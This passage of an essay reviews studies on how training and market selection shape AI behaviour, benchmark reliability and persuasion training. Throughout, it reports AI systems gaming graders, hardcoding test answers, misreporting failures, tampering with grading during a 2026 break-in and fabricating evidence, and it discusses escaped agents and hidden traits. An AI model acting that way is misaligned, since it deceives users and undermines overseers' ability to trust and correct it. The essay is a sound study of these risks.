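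Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. By the end of the other runs, wrong hints had almost no effect. The estimates from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured changes, on a scale where 1 means the model always followed the hint.

The habit of following hints probably spread because it earned more reward, not as a side effect of something else that did. The sample question has four options, so a blind guess is right 25 per cent of the time, and copying a hint that is right half the time doubles that. A model that can't reliably do the sum would therefore earn more reward by copying. The habit didn't take hold in the runs where hints were right 25 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing, or 10 per cent of the time, which is worse. A habit that spread because it was rewarded may be more worrying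 than a side effect. The reward went only to correct answers, which is what anyone would want, and training still produced a model that agrees with people who are wrong.

One of Soubki and colleagues' examples from biology has a similar problem. They present the half-metre tail feathers of male long-tailed widowbirds as a trait that goes along with success but doesn't cause it. Yet in the 1982 experiment they cite, Malte Andersson glued extra length onto some males' tails, and those males mated more successfully. Their other example works better. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

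In the remaining experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked 15 internal features, which are patterns of activity that another program had identified. Initially, five features were associated with correct answers, five with incorrect answers, and five with neither. The first group generally strengthened, the second generally weakened, and the third ended up near its starting levels. The changes levelled off after three to five steps, although the model kept improving at mathematics. Estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

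The initial correlation indicated which way a feature would move but not how far. Soubki and colleagues say that the equation accounts for past changes rather than forecasting future ones. Forecasting would require knowing how the covariance will change during training. They recommend checking for unwanted traits throughout training instead of only at the end, and suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows such a trait. This requires a way to measure the trait, and the model may learn to hide it.

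### When every copy runs the same risk

An AI agent can exist in thousands of copies that all do the same thing on the same day, which changes what selection favours. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that have to choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In its main example, the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 per cent. Within a generation, it rewards the same choice for every copy, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce.

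An individual copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But if every copy does this, they all die out the first time the environment rewards conduct. If each successful copy leaves three new ones, a line that splits its copies 80 to 20 between task and conduct grows by a factor of 3⁵ × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 20, over five typical generations, four of which reward the task. A 90 to 10 split gives about 16, and an even split gives about 8. Brennan and colleagues prove that long-run growth is highest when the split matches how often the environment rewards each choice.

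This result depends on the copies sharing the same risk. If each copy faced a separate 80 per cent chance, the copies that always chose the task would win, because they would succeed 80 per cent of the time and the mixed line only 68 per cent. It also assumes that a wrong choice leaves no copies. Companies rarely delete every copy of an agent after one bad month, though they might after a serious fraud.

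Brennan and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. The first cares only about the task. It does very well in a test environment that rewards only the task, then dies out in the real one. The second gives fixed weights to the task and to the rule, so a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule. If breaking the approval rule counts for minus £10,000, this agent will tend to break it for a discount of £50,000. The third keeps count of what the environment has rewarded in each situation and adjusts to match. Brennan and colleagues call this "socialization" when people supply the rewards.

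Later training can undo what an agent has learned this way. In an invented example, an agent starts with one imaginary reward each for conduct and the task, then sees conduct rewarded 90 times and the task 10 times, making its tally 91 to 11. If someone then trains it in a test environment that rewards only the task, the tally is even after 80 rounds. With ten times as much earlier experience, it would take 800. But the agent will break the rule more often long before the tally is even, and an agent that forgets its older experience is even easier to corrupt. A built-in prohibition avoids this problem, but it can't adapt if the rule turns out to be mistaken.

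The proofs concern an idealised learner, and the experiments used small neural networks. Brennan and colleagues don't claim that deployed language models work the same way. They also point out that matching the environment is good only if the environment rewards good conduct.

### What varied training may reward

Training rewards what a system does, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a program that earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The program learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin, but this couldn't be detected from its score because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

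*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. Two patterns that earn the same reward are equally fit, so which one a model ends up with depends on how likely each was to begin with. One pattern that earns reward almost everywhere is working out what the grader will reward and doing that, which researchers call reward-seeking.

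Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure which training pressures made a trait spread, whereas the Price equation shows only that the trait spread along with reward. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

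A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training. If every round is about invoices, a good habit for handling invoices gets 1,000 rounds of reinforcement, and so does guessing what the grader will reward. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialised habit gets only ten rounds, but guessing what the grader will reward still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, used a toy model of this process to show that reward-seeking could win even when it was very unlikely at the start, provided the training was varied enough.

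The argument assumes that guessing what the grader wants is the same skill in every environment and earns about as much reward in each. It also assumes that no good habit is as general. But careful reading helps with almost any task, and wanting to do what the user asked might too. If that motive earns as much reward as reward-seeking, varied training should strengthen it just as much. Reward-seeking has the advantage where graders make mistakes, because it earns reward for wrong answers the grader likes, and an honest motive doesn't.

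### Wolves or dogs?

Dan Hendrycks bases his forecast of selfish AI on biologists' conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers copy and modify the models that do well and drop the rest. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it furthers its own spread at the expense of others, whether or not it has any such motive. For instance, customers are more likely to renew the licence for an agent that hides its mistakes or makes itself hard to replace. People currently do the selecting, but Hendrycks doesn't think this changes much. He argues that a developer who chooses gentler systems that perform somewhat worse will lose to one who doesn't, so artificial selection under competition is in effect natural selection.

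The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that selection by people with foresight is more like domestication. Wolves had to be fierce to live by hunting, but people who bred dogs could choose the docile ones. AI developers can likewise select for the traits their customers want, and most customers want obedient software. Boudry and Friederich therefore don't expect selfishness to evolve by default, even in a ruthless market. They do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision, they would compete much as wild animals do and could be a grave danger.

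Part of this dispute is about which level of selection has the larger effect, and the Price equation can show how both sides might be partly right. Suppose two developers each have 100 agents in use. At the careful developer 10 per cent of the agents overstate their results, and at the careless one 60 per cent do, so the overall share is 35 per cent. Over the next year both developers breed against overstating and cut their own shares by five points, but the careless developer triples its sales while the careful one's stay the same. There are now 400 agents, of which 5 + 165 = 170 overstate. The overall share has risen to 42.5 per cent because the careless developer's growth outweighed the improvement within each developer.

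But the rise depends on the careless developer growing so much faster. If it had grown by only half, the overall share would have stayed at exactly 35 per cent. Whether careless developers do grow faster depends on buyers, insurers and courts, which, as Dewey would have insisted, are part of the environment too. Hendrycks's argument requires that customers can't tell or don't care, or that caution greatly reduces performance. Boudry and Friederich's requires that docile agents sell well. The answer may well differ between products, because a company soon finds out if its agent ignores instructions but may take years to find out that the agent's reports are slightly too optimistic.

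The two sides also disagree about how well breeders can see what they are breeding. A farmer who sees a bull charge somebody can decide not to breed from it. AI developers see how a model behaves in tests, but a model disposed to seek its grader's approval behaves well in tests. Developers also select among training methods, and *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a method can improve scores on the developers' measure while making the model worse at its intended job.

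Højmark and colleagues tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's more often. Apollo Research also reports that when researchers trained another model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its scoring, its average shift towards the grader's wishes rose from 33 to 86 per cent. This is a useful check on the method, because a model trained to cheat its grader ought to be unusually responsive to what the grader wants.

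*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers have published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect didn't appear. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers, but one attempt by someone on a training course can't overturn the original study, and the models may have had very different amounts and kinds of training. The prediction about varied training offers one possible explanation for the different results, and researchers could test it.

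Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that developers are selecting for something they didn't intend. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists things that current systems routinely do to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program and playing down problems. It describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a motive to do well in training and evaluation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in 2026, investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. But Brennan and colleagues note that the incident doesn't show how the agents came to behave this way, and that some agents refused to take part or helped others for no benefit.

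These observations fit neither forecast well. They count against the idea that breeders get the docility they select for. But a system that tries to please its grader isn't furthering its own spread at others' expense, at least not as an end in itself, and is closer to a dog that has learned to beg than to a wolf. It might still do serious harm if the grader makes mistakes or if the system finds a way to control the grading.

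In a discussion with readers of his blog, Boudry gave another reason to doubt that clever systems will be selfish. He argued that intelligence doesn't produce goals by itself, and that somebody has to program them or breed them through selection. One reader had compared AI to a child who learns not to take cookies while anyone is watching. Boudry replied that the child wants cookies only because of a very long evolutionary history that AI systems lack. The reader answered that wanting something is a very good way to score highly on complicated tasks, so selection for high scores will tend to produce systems that want things.

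The reader's point seems right, and Boudry's own principle allows for it, since training on scores is a form of breeding. If the results on o3 hold up, they are an example of training producing a goal that nobody chose. This is compatible with Boudry's explanation of where goals come from, but it makes that explanation much less reassuring, because we can't infer that an AI system lacks a goal just because nobody meant to give it one. However, the reader's argument doesn't show that the goal would be survival or power.

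Boudry and Friederich concede that systems that reproduce without supervision are a danger, and this danger is harder to judge. Boudry points to computer viruses and worms as a natural experiment. They have spread by themselves across billions of machines since the 1980s but have never taken over the internet, because an entire industry hunts them down. He expects the same sort of permanent arms race with AI. Another of his readers added that the feral descendants of domestic animals keep many of their bred traits. Feral dogs, for example, still wag their tails. An AI system that escaped might similarly stay fairly docile, at least for a while.

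The comparison with viruses is only partly reassuring. A virus mostly repeats what its author wrote, while an AI agent can try something else when a defence stops it, and the agents in the 2026 incident worked together to get into another company's systems. Continuing to run on someone else's systems is still much harder than breaking in. As one of Boudry's readers observed, every processor has an owner who wants to use it, and a large model needs so much computing power that stealing it would be hard to hide. That is a real obstacle for an agent that has to steal computing power, but an agent that can make payments without anyone's approval could rent it.

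## How much does winning a benchmark or a market show about ability?

Selection can spread habits that nobody asked for, but it usually spreads some ability too, so the finance manager could fall back on the narrower claim that Agent 7 is good at its job. This claim treats winning as a sign of skill, much as what Moore called a criterion is a sign of goodness. An agent that got more invoices right is probably better at invoices. Spencer's critics did not object to inferences of this kind, which are only as good as the evidence for them.

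Even a short test can give quite strong evidence of ability. Suppose half the agents on the market get 95 per cent of invoices right and the other half get 80 per cent right. On a test of 20 invoices, a good agent has a 74 per cent chance of getting at least 19 right, and a poor one has a 7 per cent chance. If we know only that an agent got at least 19 right, the odds are more than ten to one that it's a good one.

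High scores in AI have also come with real achievements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began and 15.8 per cent by July 2026. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1.) The best agent still fails most projects, but an agent could only rarely produce a building design that satisfies a judge by luck.

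Repeat custom is also some evidence of ability. A company that renews its licence after a year has seen how the agent handles unusual invoices, software updates and the end of the tax year, none of which a short trial would cover.

### The top of a noisy list

Suppose ten agents are equally able, and each would average 70 points over many tests. In a single test, luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall between 68 and 72. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so we should expect the winner to score about 73, which is 3 points above its long-run average. We should expect the runner-up to score about 72, so the winner will seem slightly more able than the runner-up.

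Each agent's score in this example is right on average, so the error comes from picking the highest score, not from the test. If we retested all ten, the winner's expected score would be 70, and its chance of winning again would be one in ten.

Real agents differ in ability, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. How much depends on how widely ability varies compared with luck. If true ability also has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best estimate is that half of the winner's lead over the average score reflects ability. If true ability has a standard deviation of 6 points, that share rises to nine-tenths. In both cases Agent 7 is still the best choice among the ten, but luck does affect any estimate of how many mistakes it will make, which the company needs to know before it stops checking.

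Publishing only the best of several scores overstates a model's ability. The overstatement grows with the number of attempts, which outsiders often don't know. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. At the time, the site let a few favoured companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon gained most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that corresponds to winning roughly 64 per cent of votes against the other model. The researchers then entered multiple variants in the real arena and found that a company could gain an advantage even if its variants were identical.

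Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release, and Yang and Chen (2026) use that figure as a reference point in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* If the variants were equally able and their luck was independent, the best of the 27 would score about two standard deviations too high. But variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so their luck is partly shared, and picking the best inflates the score by less. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders can't see how similar a company's variants were, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts a published lead could survive under each assumption about their similarity.

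They also checked 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model is better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, even assuming nobody had secretly tested variants. The median gap was about a sixth of its standard error.

This is a smaller problem for leaderboards than it sounds, because in a ranking of almost 400 models, neighbours are bound to be close together, and the first model may still be far better than the two-hundredth. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none. But companies advertise, and newspapers report, that a model is first rather than second, which is a claim about neighbours. On the board's first version, the leader's margin did pass the ordinary statistical test. Whether it would still pass after a correction for 27 hidden variants depends on how similar those variants were.

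### Practising for the test

Retesting gets rid of luck, but it doesn't help if a developer has prepared the system for that test. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

Suppose two developers each have 100 days to improve an agent. A day spent on general improvements adds 0.1 points to the agent's benchmark score and makes it slightly better at real work. A day spent practising on questions like the benchmark's adds 0.3 points and does nothing for real work. If one developer spends every day on general improvements and the other spends every day practising, the second wins by 30 points to 10, but only the first has made its agent better at real work. Before the benchmark affected sales, neither developer had a reason to practise for it, so higher scores went with better agents. That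 link breaks when people start relying on scores to judge quality, because developers then have a reason to practise.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this with teaching a high-school student to the SAT. The three work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They give two other reasons why benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. The tasks are often easy to grade, and designers often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones rather than models from people. Some benchmarks are also badly made. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it passed one, judged three flawed and couldn't find enough information to judge the other four.

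Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and people can check how far it has gone in a given case by changing the test. Epoch did this with Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy video game that models had read a lot about. GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of its games at the basic difficulty. The researchers then gave the models a sequel that came out this year, and the top ones still did reasonably well, so they weren't just repeating what they had read. Astra won 35 per cent of games at the sequel's hardest setting. It won 17 per cent at the original's hardest setting, which is more difficult and where the best human players win an estimated 85 per cent.

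### What the job needs and the test leaves out

An honest, accurate benchmark score can still measure the wrong thing. Epoch compared benchmark results with its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders checked the results against the requirements for a human employee's work, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

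Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent each, but these scores may overstate how much of the job they did, because they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted the same work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite being given many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

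Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. The index compares models with one another, so a model can lead it without being good enough for a particular job.

The sample is too small to settle which model is better at work in general. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. Over 11 tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of about 9 points, so one of two equally good models could easily finish several points ahead by luck. All the tasks also come from one organisation, whose staff care a great deal about clean charts and careful experiments. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could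 usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them makes AI look worse at the whole job than it is. Even so, an employer who had given these tasks to the index's top models would have received work below the employer's usual standard.

Which model wins also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but finds it poor at software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a similar pattern for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, which beat Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by three on the software index. A company that buys the overall leader for programming is therefore choosing it partly for mathematical ability the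 company won't use.

A system can also score well on average while almost never finishing a task properly. If a job has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only 4 per cent of the time. Something like this seems to happen in practice. *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, in The Decoder, describes a benchmark of projects that would take people several weeks. Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3 per cent of tasks. Newer models have since overtaken it, and some requirements matter more than others, but a single mistake can defeat the purpose of a task, as when an invoice has the right amount but the wrong bank account.

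Sometimes the missing requirement is one that the customer didn't know to mention. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax, but not that she would lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past August 2027. The agent would get full marks on a test that graded only the answer to her question. Surge AI sells data for training and testing models, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary tests miss things, but a good accountant would have mentioned the deadline.

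Doing well at the parts of a job doesn't guarantee doing well at the whole. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, note that models can write research software, build datasets and improve a given metric. But when Epoch asked recent models to discover a new training method on their own, their best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the improvement achieved by a published human method that the models had never seen. This is a high standard, because the comparison was with a single paper, presumably chosen because it was good.

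### Luck and the Chicago road

Market success is also uncertain evidence of ability, even though customers pay for what works and nobody has to write a test. Economists commonly assumed that firms choose whatever will maximise their profits, and critics objected that managers don't know enough to do that. The economist Armen Alchian replied in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that economists didn't need the assumption, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. An economist who knows which kinds of firm are profitable under given conditions can therefore predict which kinds will become common.

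The economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still driving are on that road, and we might call them wise or efficient, though they were just lucky. If someone moves the petrol to a different road, the travellers stranded there will start driving again and those who had succeeded will stop, though no one's driving ability has changed.

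Long success can also come from luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and in each of them one player would have been ahead the whole time. Someone who met only those players might mistake their luck for skill. Alchian concluded that we can't infer anything from a firm's hundred-year survival until we know how many firms started out. Anyone reading a leaderboard likewise needs to know how many variants a company tried and didn't publish.

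He also pointed out that a firm has to beat only its actual competitors, just as the prize in a race goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". Profit is therefore a sign that a firm is better than its competitors, but the firm may still not be very good.

This doesn't mean that markets are random, and Alchian didn't think they were. He removed skill and foresight from his examples to show how much could happen without them, then added them back. The economics site Econlib summarises his conclusion more favourably, as saying that surviving companies came close to maximising profits "by luck or by design". That is most plausible where firms try many different things and conditions stay the same long enough for those far from the best approach to fail. Neither is true of AI agents yet. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, two months after Fable 5.1,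 and no product has lasted long enough for a market to test it this way.

Outside intervention has already affected competition between AI companies. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch's index. Anthropic then suspended access to it after a US government directive, according to the news site ProPakistani. Customers who switched to a rival that week had no new evidence about which model was more able.

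### Why else an AI product might sell

Price is the easiest of these other causes to see. Fable 5.2 went on sale in November for 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra, in what *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes as a price war. If Fable 5.2's sales rise, the discount will account for some of the rise. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, so a product that sells well on price this spring may be expensive by autumn.

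A model can outsell its competitors because it is cheaper, even if it is no more able. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report that two models tied for first place on 21 real tasks in Rails, a toolkit for building websites, with 58 successes in 63 runs. One cost $75 for the whole set and the other $120, and the cheaper one was also faster. Buyers would have good reason to choose the cheaper model, but its larger sales wouldn't show that it was better at programming. The most able system can also be a bad purchase. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, points out that Fable 5.2's leading score on another index took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Processing an invoice would take far less time and money, but a company might still choose a weaker model and use the savings to pay a clerk.

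Distribution matters because people tend to use what they already have. Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into office software that many companies already pay for, so some of them will use it without comparing it with alternatives. Lock-in keeps customers who would otherwise leave. Suppose a rival agent would save a company £8,000 a year, but connecting it to the bank and retraining staff would cost £30,000. Over a three-year contract the company would lose £6,000 by switching, so it renews. The supplier can report the renewal as loyalty even if the customer is unhappy with the product.

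A product can sell better than its quality justifies when some of its costs fall on people other than the buyer. An agent might save its owner £2 on each slightly unclear invoice by sending it back to the supplier, who then spends £5 worth of time on it. The owner buys more licences, although the two companies together are £3 worse off each time. Sales figures don't separate these causes from quality, and it's hard to say how large each one is for AI agents today. Repeat custom is good evidence of ability when buyers can see a product's mistakes, bear the consequences themselves, and switch easily. That is roughly true of a company that buys software to write its own website, but not of one whose agent creates work for other companies' accounts departments.

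### Finding out about one job

For a company that builds websites with Rails, the Rails test is more useful than any general index because its tasks are samples of the company's work. It also ran each task several times and reported successes, cost and time. It can't show whether a model with 58 successes is better than one with 57, but a buyer doesn't need to know that. Both models succeeded in about nine runs in ten, and the buyer can decide whether that is enough.

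For Agent 7, the company would want invoices that neither the developers nor the agent had seen, and it would want to know how many versions the developers had tried on similar invoices. The company used the first trial to pick a winner, so it should run a second to measure how good the winner is. In that trial, the agent should have the same tools, time and budget as it would in the job. The company should also test the version it will use, since an update may change the results.

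The company would also need to test separately for rare, expensive mistakes. The thousand old invoices in the original trial may have included only two or three forgeries, so Agent 7 could have paid every forged invoice and still come first. Catching 30 forgeries out of 30 would only suggest that it misses fewer than one in ten, since an agent that misses one in ten would catch all 30 about 4 per cent of the time. To be similarly confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred, the company would have to show it about 300 forgeries and see it catch them all. Somebody trying to fool Agent 7 should write these forgeries, with new ones each year because criminals learn what gets through.

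## Do the systems that win also behave well?

If Agent 7 catches all 300 forgeries, the company knows that it is good at spotting forged invoices, but not whether it tells suppliers the truth or keeps to a spending limit when breaking it would clear a backlog. An agent behaves well if it is honest with people and stays within the limits they set, even when it could score higher by doing otherwise. If winners reliably behaved like this, winning would be a criterion of trustworthiness in Moore's sense, and the finance manager could cite Agent 7's win as evidence of its conduct as well as its skill.

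The systems that win could plausibly also behave well. An agent that reads its instructions closely will make fewer mistakes, and will also notice the line that forbids payments to new accounts. But selection spreads any trait correlated with winning, as the Price equation shows, and dishonesty is sometimes one of those traits.

### Pitches, speeches and posts

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained language models to win over an audience and then checked whether they had become less honest. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the ancient god Moloch as a name for competition that pushes people to sacrifice what they value.

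The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small and openly available. They wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models' instructions were to write persuasive messages but stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

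Another model, GPT-4o-mini, served as the audience during training in place of people. It played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor. Each character read two messages, wrote thoughts about them and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model being trained wrote two messages about each item, then learned to imitate the one most characters preferred and the reasoning that had led to it. The other method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the characters' thoughts. GPT-4o then judged whether messages written before and after training were misleading or harmful.

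El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent rise in vote share with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement with a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation.

### What those percentages measure

The gains and the harms are on different scales. The gains are in percentage points above the 50 per cent of contests that equally persuasive models would each win, so a gain of 6.3 means that the trained model won 56.3 per cent of its contests against the untrained one. The harms are relative increases, mostly in things that were rare to begin with.

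Two of the three pairs also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3 comes from Llama trained by the simpler method, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent. The 14.0 comes from Llama trained with text feedback. In the election pair, the votes are Llama's and the disinformation is Qwen's. Matching each gain with the harm from the same run gives a clearer picture:

| Contest and harm | Model and training | Contests won | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
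|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, simpler method | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, simpler method | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
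| Social media, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The widely cited 14 per cent increase in misleading pitches is a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of all pitches, or about three more in a thousand. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged 2.54 per cent as misleading both before and after training. This is very weak evidence that this model became more deceptive.

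The evidence that Qwen's social media disinformation increased is much firmer. Across three rounds of judging, the rate was between 1.56 and 1.76 per cent before training and between 4.69 and 4.89 per cent afterwards. In a million posts, that increase would mean about 31,000 more containing disinformation. But "disinformation" here means any number that isn't in the source. In one example, the article said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people and the trained model wrote 80. The measure therefore counts careless rounding as disinformation and misses lies that contain no numbers. Llama improved on the same measure, even though it also won more contests.

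The overall pattern is more convincing than any headline figure. Two models, two training methods and five kinds of harm gave 20 comparisons, and harm increased in 18 of them. El and Zou then repeated the work with an audience that GPT-4o-mini played from bare demographic profiles, such as a low-income 27-year-old man in a city. The models again became more persuasive, but harm increased in only 13 of the 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populist language rose fairly consistently. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

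The main control was the untrained model. But some of the change may come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of anyone's preferences. A second control, trained on randomly chosen messages, would have tested this. Without it, we can't say how much of the harm came from competition.

### An audience that can't open the box

El and Zou tested whether the persuasion worked on people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one from Llama before training and one from after, and chose the trained model's description 520 times out of 925. That is 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent from the simulated shoppers. Only 38 people took part, each making about 25 choices, so the result is less certain than it would be if all 925 choices were independent. Still, it suggests that simulated shoppers can predict which pitch real ones will prefer.

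Success with simulated shoppers doesn't show that the models can predict what happens after a sale. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. The simulated shoppers couldn't receive the case, return it or leave a bad review, so the model wasn't penalised for making this up. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications because they know things that a simulated audience doesn't. Their experiment is therefore best read as evidence about contests in which nobody checks the competitors' claims.

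Some real markets are like that, especially where the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs, as a car mechanic usually does. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes simulations of such markets with AI agents as both buyers and sellers. Sellers got away with widespread fraud because the buyers looked mostly at price, and in repeated trading most buyers ended up with a single seller. Success in such a market shows that a seller can attract buyers who don't check its work. However, prices were lower than in comparable experiments with people, and efficiency was generally higher.

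### Prosecutors who invent evidence

Later experiments have found larger effects. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in criminal cases that London's Old Bailey heard between 1674 and 1913. Another model played the juror and reported after each speech how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor earned reward for raising that figure. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judging model could check whether the prosecutor had made something up.

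The smaller prosecutor initially moved a juror from 10 per cent to 59 per cent on average, and after 100 training steps it moved the juror to 96 per cent. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when trying to persuade people to view a house or change their diet, tasks they hadn't practised.

Logical argument, like fabrication, was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so training could strengthen both. Not all the fabrications were deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true, the models sometimes answered yes, and they got worse at recognising fabrications as training went on.

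Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic that the judging model found. The juror's belief could rise by at most 0.9, so using three kinds cancelled the reward for complete success. The penalty cut the number of forbidden tactics by more than half, but the prosecutors' persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter, compared with at least three-quarters when they could say anything. Models that had first studied honest speeches by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, did better on both counts.

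Coercive tactics, such as threats, declined more than distortions of fact. This may be partly because the penalty counted kinds of tactic, not individual lies. Once a prosecutor had invented one piece of evidence, it could invent five more without losing any more reward. After the models were taught to recognise fabrications, they did so almost perfectly but still fabricated about as often.

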